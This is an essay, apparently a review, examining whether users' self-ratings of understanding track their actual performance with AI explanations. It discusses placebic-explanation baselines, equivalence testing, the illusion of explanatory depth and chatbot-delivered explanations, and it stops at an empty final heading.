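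Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, also found that explanations raised both self-rated understanding and accuracy. Participants judged from photographs of meals, with advice from a simulated AI, whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. Those who received explanations rated their understanding of the AI's recommendations slightly higher than those who received none (3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.67) and made more correct decisions (74%, compared with 68%).

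The results for explanations can be set side by side, with "no clear change" for differences that were not statistically significant.

| Change | Self-ratings | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% correct heatmaps instead of 55% (Baer and colleagues) | Higher | Higher |
| Interactive instead of static interface (Cheng and colleagues) | Higher | Higher |
| Explanations added to advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | Higher | Higher |
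| Important features added (Kalff and Simbeck) | Higher | Higher only with high AI literacy |
| Counterfactual instead of causal explanations (Warren and colleagues) | Higher | No clear change |
| White-box instead of black-box interface (Cheng and colleagues) | No clear change | Higher |
| "What if?" panel added (Kalff and Simbeck) | Higher | Lower with low AI literacy, otherwise no clear change |
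| Ranking criteria added (Kalff and Simbeck) | Higher | Lower |

The ratings went up in seven of the eight rows, whether or not performance improved. A developer who adds an explanation and sees ratings rise has learned little, because they would probably have risen even if the explanation had been unhelpful or harmful. A fall in ratings would be more informative because it is less common. These few studies are not a random sample, and researchers may be more inclined to report a gap between ratings and performance because it is surprising, but the larger set that Rong and colleagues reviewed shows a similar pattern.

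### When the test misleads as well

Buçinca and colleagues also compared two types of explanation in two experiments. One type showed four photographs of similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people did a forward simulation test. In the second, described above, people made their own decisions with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both types of explanation.

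On the forward simulation test, people made 64% correct predictions with both types of explanation, photographs and a list of ingredients. The two types differed when people made decisions and the AI's advice was wrong. People still reached the right answer 63% of the time with photographs, compared with 48% with the list of ingredients. A researcher who relied on the forward simulation test would have missed this difference. Each person saw only a few pieces of wrong advice, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and obtained the same main results.

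Asking users would not have revealed which type of explanation better helped them catch the AI's mistakes. In the decision experiment, people rated their understanding about equally for the two types. When they had to choose, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, although they were less able to catch its mistakes. In the forward simulation experiment, 62% preferred the AI that showed photographs. The type most people preferred therefore depended on the task they had used the explanations for.

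Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to effort. People predicting an AI's output must study its explanation, and in the first experiment they found the lists of ingredients more demanding. People deciding about a meal can glance at the list, see that the AI has apparently recognised the food, and accept its advice. In a third study, 11 people made the same kind of decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as people had in the forward simulation experiment. Talking about the explanations may have made them read more carefully.

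## Can users tell an informative explanation from an empty one?

Ratings can show which users learned more from an explanation without showing which of two explanations is more informative. For example, a friendlier tone could raise every reader's rating of the worse explanation until its average matched that of the better one. Within each explanation, the readers who learned more could still give higher ratings. Most users also see only one version of an explanation, so they may not realise that a more useful one was possible.

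A good way to check for this problem is to compare users' ratings of an informative explanation with their ratings of a placebic (empty) one. If the ratings cannot distinguish these two, they are unlikely to distinguish two competent designs.

### Empty reasons at a photocopier

The term "placebic" comes from *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In the paper's best-known experiment, an experimenter in a university library in New York approached 120 people who were about to use a copying machine and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

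| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one, but for big favours it worked no better than giving no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the form of a request and only attend to its content when agreeing would take some effort.

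There is little evidence for this. For small favours, 14 of 15 people agreed when given an empty reason, compared with nine of 15 when given no reason. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) puts the standard error of this 33-point difference at 14 points. It also criticises later writers who ignore the results for big favours and claim that any reason will do. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, Folkes did not reproduce the original result. People at copiers agreed less often when the experimenter said they didn't want to wait than when they said they felt really sick, so people were evidently listening to the reason. Langer's team replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

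### A placebo for AI explanations

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for their "mother", who wanted to lose weight. Ten received no explanations, ten received placebic ones and ten received real ones. When the app asked for the mother's age, weight and height, the placebic group read that the algorithm takes these into account. The group given real explanations read that the algorithm uses them to calculate numbers such as her body mass index and minimum calorie intake, and then creates the plan from those numbers.

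Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of ten given real explanations and two of ten given none. Real explanations scored slightly higher than placebic ones on whether they had made the algorithm more understandable, with a median of 5 out of 5 against 4. With only ten people per group, either pattern could be chance.

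Eiband and colleagues did not test what participants understood, and there was little to understand because the mock-up had no working algorithm. The real explanations were also rather vague, so people who rated them about the same as the empty ones may have been roughly right.

The study's more lasting contribution is its proposal to use placebic explanations as a baseline. If a study only compares an explanation with no explanation, higher ratings could come from the text's content or just from the presence of a text. A placebic group separates these effects, as a sugar pill separates a drug's chemical effect from the effect of receiving treatment.

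### When to claim a pension

Shymanski, Brue and Sen combined this baseline with a test in *Beyond Satisfaction*. Their 189 participants learned to choose when people should file for Social Security, the US public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. People who file later get larger monthly payments but for fewer years.

Everyone practised on ten cases and, after each one, saw the best filing age and how many years off they had been. One group of 63 people saw only this feedback. The other two groups of 63 also read an explanation that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an "AI agent". All participants then took a test with ten new cases and no explanations, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

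One practice case involved a single person whose best filing age was 70. In the placebic version, participants read that filing at 70 gives this person the most benefits in the long run. In the informative version (which the team calls "actionable"), they read that this person will live long and should therefore file late to get larger monthly payments. Both texts are true, but the placebic one repeats an answer already on the screen, while the informative one contains a rule participants could apply to the next case.

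On the test, people who had read informative explanations were off by 2.52 years per choice on average, compared with 3.05 years for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. The difference between informative and placebic explanations was statistically significant (*p* = .0025), so the test could distinguish between the two kinds of explanation.

The paper's abstract also reports that people performed better with informative explanations than with none. Of the two measures of performance, the advantage was significant for bonus pay (*p* = .036) but not quite for error, where it was 0.35 years (*p* = .073). The bonus for each choice fell by a quarter for every year of error, so any error of four years or more earned nothing. Informative explanations may have helped people get more answers nearly right without much improving their worst ones.

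### How to show that two ratings are the same

After the test, participants rated several statements from 1 to 7. Those who had read informative explanations were not significantly more satisfied with the agent than those who had read placebic ones (*p* = .84). This result alone would not show that the two groups were equally satisfied. Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests* that a non-significant result only means that the data would be unsurprising if there were no true difference. Small studies often produce non-significant results even when there is a true difference.

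An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Pharmacologists use it to show, for instance, that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter, Δ, and then tries to rule out a true difference of Δ or more in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests:

$$t_1 = \frac{D + \Delta}{SE} \qquad t_2 = \frac{D - \Delta}{SE}$$

Here *D* is the observed difference and *SE* is its standard error. If *t*<sub>1</sub> is high enough and *t*<sub>2</sub> is low enough, the researcher can conclude that the true difference lies between −Δ and +Δ.

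The Social Security team set Δ at half a point. The published statistics imply that satisfaction with the agent was about 0.053 points higher with informative explanations, with a standard error of about 0.266. The test statistic for the harder test to pass is then (0.053 − 0.5)/0.266, or about −1.68, which gives a *p* of .048, so the ratings narrowly count as equivalent.

The same calculation gives approximate confidence intervals for all three of the study's ratings. Two groups are equivalent if the 90% interval lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5, and significantly different if the 95% interval excludes zero. If neither is true, the result is undetermined.

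| Rating | Informative minus placebic | 90% interval | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | +0.05 | −0.39 to +0.49 | −0.47 to +0.58 | Equivalent |
| Satisfaction with the practice section | +0.33 | −0.09 to +0.75 | −0.17 to +0.83 | Undetermined |
| Explanatory power | +0.44 | +0.01 to +0.88 | −0.07 to +0.96 | Undetermined |

Equivalence depends on Δ, and the team's only reason for choosing half a point is the length of the scale. A slightly stricter limit would have changed the result for satisfaction with the agent. The team also used a limit of half a year to show that placebic explanations and no explanations led to equivalent test errors. By that standard, the 0.35-year advantage of informative explanations over none would also be too small to matter.

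The result for explanatory power is more favourable to self-ratings than the paper's headline suggests. Users rated informative explanations about 0.3 standard deviations higher than placebic ones, while the difference on the test was about 0.6. Lakens notes that a study needs 176 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3, and this one had 63. Users may well have noticed some of the difference between the texts, though their ratings reflected it less clearly than the test scores did.

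### What were the users satisfied with?

The team wrote its own rating items instead of using Hoffman's scale. Two of the three statements in its "satisfaction with the agent" measure were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and only one was about the explanations. People can enjoy an agent that teaches them nothing. The items on explanatory power, such as whether the explanations "helped me understand the scenarios better", are closer to Hoffman's item on understanding, but their result was undetermined. The study therefore does not show that Hoffman's scale would have failed to separate the two kinds of text.

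Satisfaction with the practice section did not differ significantly between users given placebic explanations and users given none (*p* = .61), although the team had expected placebic explanations to increase it.

People who rated the explanatory power more highly made smaller errors on the test (*r* = −.32), which accounts for about 10% of the variation in errors. Very little of this correlation comes from the difference between the two texts, since it would still be about −.29 among people who had read the same kind. Ratings of explanatory power were therefore somewhat useful for finding the users who had done well, although they did not clearly identify the text that had helped. Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (*r* = −.07).

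However, participants gave their ratings after the test, which had shown them their error after every answer. Someone whose errors stayed small could have credited the explanations without any sense of what they had understood. Only ratings collected before the test could rule this out.

### The same comparison with chess puzzles

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught people two chess tactics, including the fork, in which a single piece attacks two others at once. When a participant chose a wrong move during practice, an agent recommended the right one. A placebic explanation was that the move was the most advantageous, and an informative one was that it forked the king and rook with a pawn.

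Test scores combined speed and accuracy:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{moves} \times \text{seconds}}}$$

The average was .129 after informative explanations, .102 after placebic ones and .110 after none. For someone who solved a puzzle in the minimum of two moves, these scores correspond to about 30, 48 and 41 seconds. As in the Social Security study, scores were significantly higher after informative explanations than after placebic ones (*p* = .024), but not significantly higher than after none. The team excluded 163 of the 371 attempts from these averages because people did not finish the puzzle, took over five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. The averages therefore measure how efficiently people solved puzzles when they succeeded, but not how often they did.

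None of the ratings differed significantly between groups, and users tended to rate informative explanations slightly lower on explanatory power than placebic ones. Shymanski and colleagues conclude from this that the quality of an explanation doesn't affect satisfaction as long as the explanation appears relevant to the task. But they did not run an equivalence test, and their groups of 32 and 35 people were too small for a useful one. By Lakens's figures, groups of that size have a good chance of showing equivalence only if the researcher ignores differences as large as about 0.7 standard deviations. That is more than the difference in test errors between informative and placebic explanations in the Social Security study.

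In both experiments, the group given placebic explanations had the worst average test result, though never significantly worse than the group without explanations. A researcher who compares a new explanation only with a placebic one may therefore overstate how much it helps, and should also include a group without explanations.

### Explanations that look wrong

Users give lower ratings when an explanation visibly conflicts with what they know. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with the answers of a simulated classifier. One group saw highlights on features such as eyes and ears, a second saw highlights on the background or nondescript patches of fur, and a third saw no highlights. The second group rated their highlights as much worse explanations than the first group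 rated theirs. They also expected the classifier to make more mistakes on new photographs than the other groups did, although it had been equally accurate for all three.

These "meaningless" explanations still contained information. A user can learn from a highlight on the grass that the classifier relies on the grass, which is a good reason to doubt the classifier. Nourani and colleagues acknowledge that such a highlight could accurately describe a real model. The low ratings were also partly a result of the study's design, because the researchers had tested the highlights on 14 people beforehand and revised or dropped those that were not rated as intended.

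Anyone can see that grass is not part of a cat, but few participants in the Social Security study knew enough about pensions to notice what a text left out. Baer and colleagues' experiment used abstract curves, so users had no prior knowledge to draw on, and their ratings fell only modestly as the heatmaps became less correct. But the volunteers who rated Hoffman's good and bad explanations had errors and technical language to react to.

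An explanation that sounds right but belongs to another case is harder to spot. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human readers. The models judged how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was likely to be. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a written explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one for a different week, while their accuracy barely changed.

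Lukassen and colleagues attribute the increase in confidence to the presence of a text, not its content. That is a strong conclusion to draw from differences of about a tenth of a point, especially as the increase for mismatched explanations was not quite significant (*p* = .051). The results also aren't direct evidence about people, but the method would be worth trying with human users because explanations for other cases match the real ones in length and style. They are misleading rather than empty, so they would complement a placebic group but could not replace it.

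In nine experiments with 6,698 participants, reported in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo found that, under some conditions, jargon made scientific explanations more satisfying but less comprehensible. If the same holds for explanations of AI systems, replacing technical terms with plain words could improve users' understanding but lower their satisfaction scores.

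## Do people overrate how well they understand an explanation?

A rating and a test score are in different units, so researchers look for overconfidence by asking people for the same rating twice. Psychologists developed this method with everyday objects. For example, they ask people to rate how well they understand a zipper, explain how it works, and then rate their understanding again. A lower second rating suggests that people overrated their understanding at first, but only if the second rating is more accurate than the first, which is harder to establish than it looks.

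### Zippers, helicopters and film plots

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. People learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as can openers. For four of the items, they wrote an explanation in which each step had to lead to the next. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to forward flight, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after the writing and again after the question. After reading the expert's explanation, they judged that their initial understanding had been shallow.

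Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of causal mechanisms (how helicopters work) more than their knowledge of facts (national capitals), stories (film plots) or procedures (cooking pasta). The comparison serves as a kind of control, because if people became more modest whenever someone repeated a question, or were equally overconfident about everything, their ratings should have fallen as much for film plots as for helicopters.

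The drop in self-rated understanding from explaining alone can be small. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) had 240 people rate their understanding of six devices from 1 to 7, explain one of them, and rate all six again. The average rating for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Chromik and colleagues summarise four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed, and expected two of them to matter for AI explanations. One is that people overestimate how much of what they see they will remember. A lender looking at a table of coloured feature attributions can read the patterns from it and may not notice how few they would remember without it. The other is that people who can name the main parts of a system tend to assume they also know how it works in more detail. A user of the lending platform could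 name all seven features and still not know how they interact. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes the same mistake in physics, where learners who understand what they can observe assume they also understand the mechanism behind it.

The remaining two causes apply to complicated explanations of any kind. First, it is unclear when an explanation is complete, whereas anyone who can name the capital of Peru knows that the answer is complete. Second, most people rarely have to explain complex things, so they have few chances to find out that they can't.

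### Rating the same loan model up to five times

It wasn't obvious that the illusion of understanding would carry over to AI. According to Cadario and colleagues (2021), asking people to explain how a doctor recognises a possibly cancerous skin blemish can dispel the illusion, but asking them to explain how an AI system does it is less effective. People may already know that they don't understand AI, or they may fail to notice the gaps in their explanations.

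Chromik and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first systematic test with AI explanations. They recruited 40 people through a university mailing list and 107 online workers. A moderator guided the first group through the study by video call, while the online workers took part unsupervised. Most participants in both groups said they had no practical knowledge of AI. Participants had up to ten minutes to explore a table of 16 loan requests with predicted risks and feature attributions, and they could load other requests or invent one and see its predicted risk. They then wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model makes its predictions, took the eight-question test and saw their results. The online group had also spent about five minutes with a version of the table that showed only the predictions.

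| Average rating (1 to 7) after … | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing their own explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between exploring the explanations and seeing their results, 25 of the 40 supervised participants and 77 of the 107 online participants lowered their ratings. The average drops of 0.87 and 1.11 points were both statistically significant. Chromik and colleagues conclude that people had fallen for the illusion.

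On the test, the supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, about one more than the 1.9 expected from guessing. But many of the wrong answers were close. On average, answers were 1.07 ranges away from the right one in the supervised group and 1.22 in the online group, compared with 1.7 for guessing. Participants had therefore learned a little about the model.

The two groups lowered their ratings at different points. Supervised ratings fell by 0.65 points after people wrote their explanations. Online ratings barely changed until people saw their scores, and then fell by one point. Chromik and colleagues think supervised participants noticed the gaps in their understanding earlier because they tried harder. Supervised participants spent more time exploring the explanations (9.8 minutes, compared with 3.8) and writing (10.9 minutes, compared with 6.7). Their account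 is plausible, since someone who writes 50 words just to get to the next page may not notice that the words explain very little. But the groups also came from different places, and only the online group had rated its understanding before seeing the explanations, so supervision may not fully explain the difference.

Six of the supervised participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of how a shallow understanding develops. They remembered striking cases as rules, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and overlooked other features that had contributed, such as gender. Some assumed that increasing a feature's value would always move the AI's prediction in the same direction. When they found a case where it didn't, they called the AI illogical instead of revising the assumption.

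### Was the first rating too high?

A low test score doesn't prove that the earlier ratings were wrong. On the lending platform's scale, a 4 only meant knowing which features mattered most. Choosing the right risk range for a new applicant also requires knowing roughly how much each value counts, so someone could honestly choose 4 and still get only three of the eight questions right.

The online group's average rating fell from 4.33, before they had seen any explanations, to 3.64 at the end. By then, they had explored the explanations, tried to describe the model's behaviour and seen the correct answer to every test question, with a feature attribution for each case. They are very unlikely to have understood the model less than when they started. Either the first rating was too high, the last was too low, or a 4 no longer meant the same thing to them.

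Disappointment could have made the last rating too low. The results page showed people how many of the eight requests they had predicted "like the AI". Even online participants who got five right lowered their ratings on average. Five is nearly two standard deviations above the online group's mean, so these were some of its best performers, although there can't have been many of them. But five out of eight looks mediocre to someone who doesn't know that guessing would give about two.

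Ratings might fall after a test because people are disappointed with their score, or because they realise they understood less than they thought. An experiment could separate these by telling half the participants what score to expect from guessing. Both halves would have the same information about the model, so if ratings fell less in the half that knew how hard the test was, part of the usual fall would be a reaction to the score. A harsher version would give people random scores and tell them the truth afterwards. Chromik and colleagues had no such comparison group. But disappointment with a score can't explain why supervised participants' ratings fell after the writing stage, before anyone had received a score.

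### Copying out a description of a bedroom

People may also lower a rating simply because someone asks for it again. They may have had more time to think, or they may take the repeated question as a hint that their first answer was too high. To test this, a study needs a group that rates its understanding twice and does an unrelated task in between.

In two further experiments, with 327 and 264 participants, Meyers and colleagues had some people explain one of six items and others copy out a paragraph describing a bedroom. Both groups then rated all six items again. The items in the second experiment (Experiment 3) included snow, earthquakes and economic policies as well as devices.

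| Average drop in rating (1 to 7) for … | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The item people had explained | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| The items they had not explained | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All items, after copying the paragraph | 0.19 | 0.15 |

In Experiment 2, the drop after copying was about half as large as the drop after explaining. Without a control group, the whole drop after explaining would have looked like an effect of explaining. Meyers and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found no drop in their control groups, so the size of the control-group drop probably depends on the procedure.

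The first two rows are stranger, because people also became less sure about things they had not tried to explain. In Experiment 3, those who explained a speedometer even rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards, but lowered their ratings for zippers, snow and everything else. On average, explaining an item in that experiment lowered its rating by only 0.06 points more than copying did. In Experiment 2 the difference was 0.17 points, which was just significant in a one-sided test (*p* = .046) but would not have been in a two-sided one. The effect on other items was larger and more consistent. These results give surprisingly little support to the standard account, in which people discover what they don't know about a thing by trying to explain it.

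Meyers and colleagues suggest that when people fail to explain one thing, their sense of ignorance spreads to the rest of their knowledge. This fits most of the results, but it is harder to square with an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson that they also describe. In that study, explaining how to boil an egg, which most people can do, lowered people's ratings of how well they understood other things by a similar amount. Having to spell out every step may be enough to change what people count as understanding, even if they succeed.

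Uneven dropout may have biased the experiments. The data from Experiment 3 include 145 people who copied and only 119 who explained, which suggests that more people gave up when they had to explain. Those who stayed may have been more inclined to reflect on their knowledge.

If repeated rating lowered scores on the lending platform as much as it did for zippers, it would account for about 0.2 of the 0.65-point drop among supervised participants after they wrote an explanation. It could also account for the online group's entire 0.14-point drop at that stage, in which case there would be no evidence that writing an explanation made them reconsider. But nobody knows whether the effect is the same size for loan models. To find out, Chromik and colleagues would have needed a group that copied text between ratings.

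### A stricter idea of "understanding"

Ratings can also fall because people start to apply a higher standard. The question "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone who asks it about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry the sound. If people first rate how well they can use a device and later rate how well they can explain its mechanism, the second rating will be lower even if both are accurate.

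In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) found that people rate their understanding of a device lower when they are led to think about its mechanism. They asked 329 students how well they understood how 41 devices work, including staplers and air fryers. The students didn't explain any of the devices or rate any device twice. Half saw a picture of each device whole, and half saw it opened up or in pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 with whole devices and 4.22 with visible parts. Ratings were lower with visible parts for every device except the spray bottle, which showed almost no difference.

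A picture of an engine may show people parts they don't recognise, which is a good reason to lower a rating. So in a second experiment, Zemla and Corral removed the pictures and had students answer unrelated true-or-false questions. Students who judged statements about mechanisms, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound, rated their understanding of the devices at 4.84 on average. The average was 5.10 for those who judged statements about purposes, such as what people use alarm clocks for, and 5.11 for those who answered no questions. Questions about purpose made no difference, perhaps because people think about function by default when they rate their understanding.

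The effect in the second experiment was much smaller, and it has another possible explanation. The questions about mechanisms were harder, and hard questions may make people less confident. Zemla and Corral suggest testing this with difficult maths problems. But other studies they review also support the idea of a changing standard. Alter and colleagues (2010) found a smaller illusion when they asked how the *parts* of a ballpoint pen enable it to work. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) found that people lowered their ratings after explaining how a political policy works, but not after listing reasons for it.

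A changed standard probably does not fully explain the fall in ratings. In their last two experiments, Meyers and colleagues told people before both ratings that understanding meant being able to say how each step causes the next, and ratings still fell. Chromik and colleagues also defined their levels in advance. People may not realise what such a definition requires until they try to meet it, but in that case it is fair to say they had overrated themselves.

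The remedy depends on whether users changed their standard or had a real illusion of understanding. If they gave a true answer to an easier question, the researcher can ask a clearer one, for instance by replacing "I understand how the system works" with "I could explain how the system combines the applicant's details into a score". If they wrongly believe they could explain it, better wording won't help, and the researcher has to ask them to try. The scale on the lending platform referred explicitly to features, weights and interactions, so participants were unlikely to be answering an easier question, and at least some of them probably did overrate what they knew.

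### Thirty minutes of work and no better test score

Explainer videos are useful for studying the illusion of understanding because they are easy to follow and viewers don't have to produce anything themselves. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) studied future primary-school teachers in a German physics course. The students watched a seven-and-a-half-minute video on energy and rated statements such as "I understood, what energy means in physics" from 1 to 5. One group then spent 30 minutes applying the ideas to new examples, such as a car driving uphill with friction, and rated their understanding again. All students then took a 20-question test on energy. The ratings came before the test, so the students' scores could not have influenced them.

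The first ratings averaged 3.60 in the task group and 3.59 in the control group. After the task, the task group's average fell to 3.30. The two groups scored about the same on the test, with 49% correct in the task group and 50% in the control group. The task therefore lowered students' ratings of their own understanding without measurably changing what they understood.

It is less clear whether the students' lower ratings were also more accurate. The control group didn't rate its understanding a second time in that session, so some of the drop could come from repeated rating. That part is probably small, since the drop was about two thirds of a standard deviation, roughly five times the drop among people who copied text in Meyers's second experiment. A bigger problem is that the questionnaire changed. Items about the video's comprehensibility no longer applied after the task, and Hörnlein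 and Kulgemeyer mention that "the video was easy to understand" became "the task was easy to understand". Students could find a demanding task harder to understand than an accessible video without changing their minds about how well they understood energy.

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer argue that students in the task group judged their understanding more accurately, mainly because their ratings correlated with test scores at .36, compared with .21 in the control group. With 88 and 96 students, a difference of that size could easily be chance (*p* is about .28). The task may have improved students' relative accuracy, but this study doesn't establish that.

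A second study with 175 students included a simpler task, in which students only had to repeat information from the video. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer conclude that the two kinds of task were similarly effective in the long term. Long-term results are hard to obtain in such a course. In the first study, only 20 students in the task group and 16 in the control group gave ratings at the follow-up a month later.

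### Do the people who know least overrate themselves most?

Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also divided the students into four groups by test score and put ratings and scores on a common scale. Students with low scores rated themselves far above their results, while those with the highest scores rated themselves slightly below theirs. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer link this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability.

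This pattern can appear even if low scorers are no worse at judging themselves than anyone else. In the control group, test scores averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 17 points. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the bottom quarter averaged about 28% and the top quarter about 72%. Ratings correlated with scores at only .21, so the two quarters' average ratings must have differed much less than their scores. The published figures imply average ratings of about 3.5 for the bottom quarter and 3.7 for the top on the five-point scale, or 62% and 67% if 1 counts as 0% and 5 as 100%.

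| | Test score | Rating, converted | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 28% | 62% | +34 points |
| Highest quarter | 72% | 67% | −5 points |

The table reproduces the published pattern from two averages, two standard deviations and one weak correlation. This is regression to the mean, in which people who are extreme on one measure tend to be closer to average on another that is only loosely related to it. Luck on the test adds to the effect, because some students in the lowest quarter guessed badly and knew more than their scores suggest. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that regression to the mean produces some of the Dunning–Kruger effect, but that how much is debated. Converting ratings to percentages is also arbitrary, since no student who chose 4 out of 5 was predicting a test score of 75%.

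Regression to the mean is a much less likely explanation for the fall in average ratings on the lending platform. It occurs when researchers select people for their extreme scores, but Chromik and colleagues averaged everyone's ratings, so chance highs and lows should roughly cancel out.

### Learning more and claiming less

If people rate their understanding against their idea of what there is to understand, a fuller explanation could lower their ratings by expanding that idea. Suppose someone reads a short article about an AI system, learns four of what seem to be five important facts, and rates their understanding 4 out of 5. An hour later, the same person knows ten facts but has learned that there are at least 25. By the same reasoning, the right rating is now 2, although the person knows more than twice as much.

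*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) describes something like this in a study of 43 people with no expertise in AI. Alone or in groups, the participants considered whether Austria's public employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. They first read a mock newspaper article about the algorithm and rated their understanding from 1 to 5. They could then consult up to 36 sheets explaining its data, calculations, use and political background, which they used to answer four questions about a fictional job-seeker. After discussing or thinking about the decision, they rated their understanding again.

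Of the 43 participants, 20 gave the same rating as before, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one. Summed across all participants, the ratings rose by only one point. Yet participants also said that they understood the algorithm better. One who had chosen 4 both times said this "good understanding" was "much more informed now". Another who had stayed at 4 found it "definitely better than before". Schmude and colleagues call this "calibrating understanding", meaning that people judge their understanding relative to the information available at the time.

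About as many people raised their self-ratings as lowered them, so the study doesn't show that fuller explanations generally lower self-ratings. Of the eight participants who began at 5, four lowered their ratings, by an average of two points, and none could go higher. Of the nine who began at 1 or 2, seven raised theirs and none lowered them. Regression to the mean would produce both patterns, so neither group alone shows whether explanations make people more or less confident.

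The study does show that an unchanged rating can hide a change that people are well aware of. Participants were not tested before they received the sheets, so the only evidence that they learned something is their own report, but it would be odd if 40 minutes with detailed explanations had taught them nothing. Cheng and colleagues proposed a similar process to explain why the bar charts in their admissions study raised test scores without clearly raising ratings. Schmude and colleagues mention a later study in which similar explanations had the opposite effect. That study attributed the difference to its subject, which was finance instead of university admissions.

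Developers who compare a short explanation with a full one are the most likely to be misled when users overrate their understanding. Users of the short version may never learn what it leaves out, so they can sincerely give it a 5. Asking users whether they understand *more* than they did before would partly avoid the problem, because they would judge their past and present understanding by their current standard. But people who have just spent a long time reading explanations may not want to admit that the explanations didn't help.

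## Do explanations from chatbots widen the gap?

A chatbot can explain a subject, such as how zippers work, or the behaviour of an AI system, such as why a model scored a loan as risky. Most experiments on how well people understand chatbots' explanations use the first kind. Results that depend on the reader probably also apply to explainable AI. For example, someone who feels informed after skimming a fluent text about zippers may well feel the same after skimming one about a loan model.

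A chatbot's explanation may also be inaccurate. Anyone can check an explanation of a zipper against a zipper, but an explanation of a loan model is harder to check. The chatbot usually works from something like a feature attribution, so its text will be wrong if the attribution misrepresents the model or if the chatbot misreads the attribution. Chatbots' accounts of their own answers are even less reliable. Sarkar (2024) argues that these are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the answer. A user could therefore remember such an account perfectly and still misunderstand the chatbot.

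### The same text with and without a chatbot

Chatbots and textbooks are hard to compare because they give people different explanations. If a chatbot's users overrate themselves more, the reason could be that its texts are smoother, shorter or less accurate. Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, avoided this problem by giving two groups the same texts, generated in advance with ChatGPT-4.5. Their 102 university students each considered four questions, such as how zippers work. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned the prepared texts. A second group read the texts on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a control group received nothing. The students then predicted on a seven-point scale how well they could explain each answer, wrote an explanation and rated it.

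Ratings fell the most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 points more than among students who only read the texts (*p* = .030) and 0.90 points more than in the control group (*p* < .001). The 0.54-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 1.03.

Because both groups had the same texts, differences in wording or accuracy cannot explain the 0.54. But only the chatbot group had asked a question, received the answer in a chat and known that it came from ChatGPT. Students who typed the question may have felt that the answer was partly theirs, or they may have read it less carefully because they felt they could ask again. Another group that read the texts under ChatGPT's name, without asking anything, would help separate the effect of knowing the source from the effects of asking in a chat.

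The larger fall also does not prove that the chatbot made students more confident. They may have expected to write better explanations, or they may have written worse ones and rated them accordingly. There is some evidence for worse explanations. They were significantly shorter than those of the students who only read the texts, and *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports that they were also less accurate. That finding rests partly on length and variety of vocabulary, which are poor measures of accuracy, but people who scored the explanations also found them less accurate. The chatbot group therefore seems to have learned less from the same words.

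### Understanding ChatGPT itself

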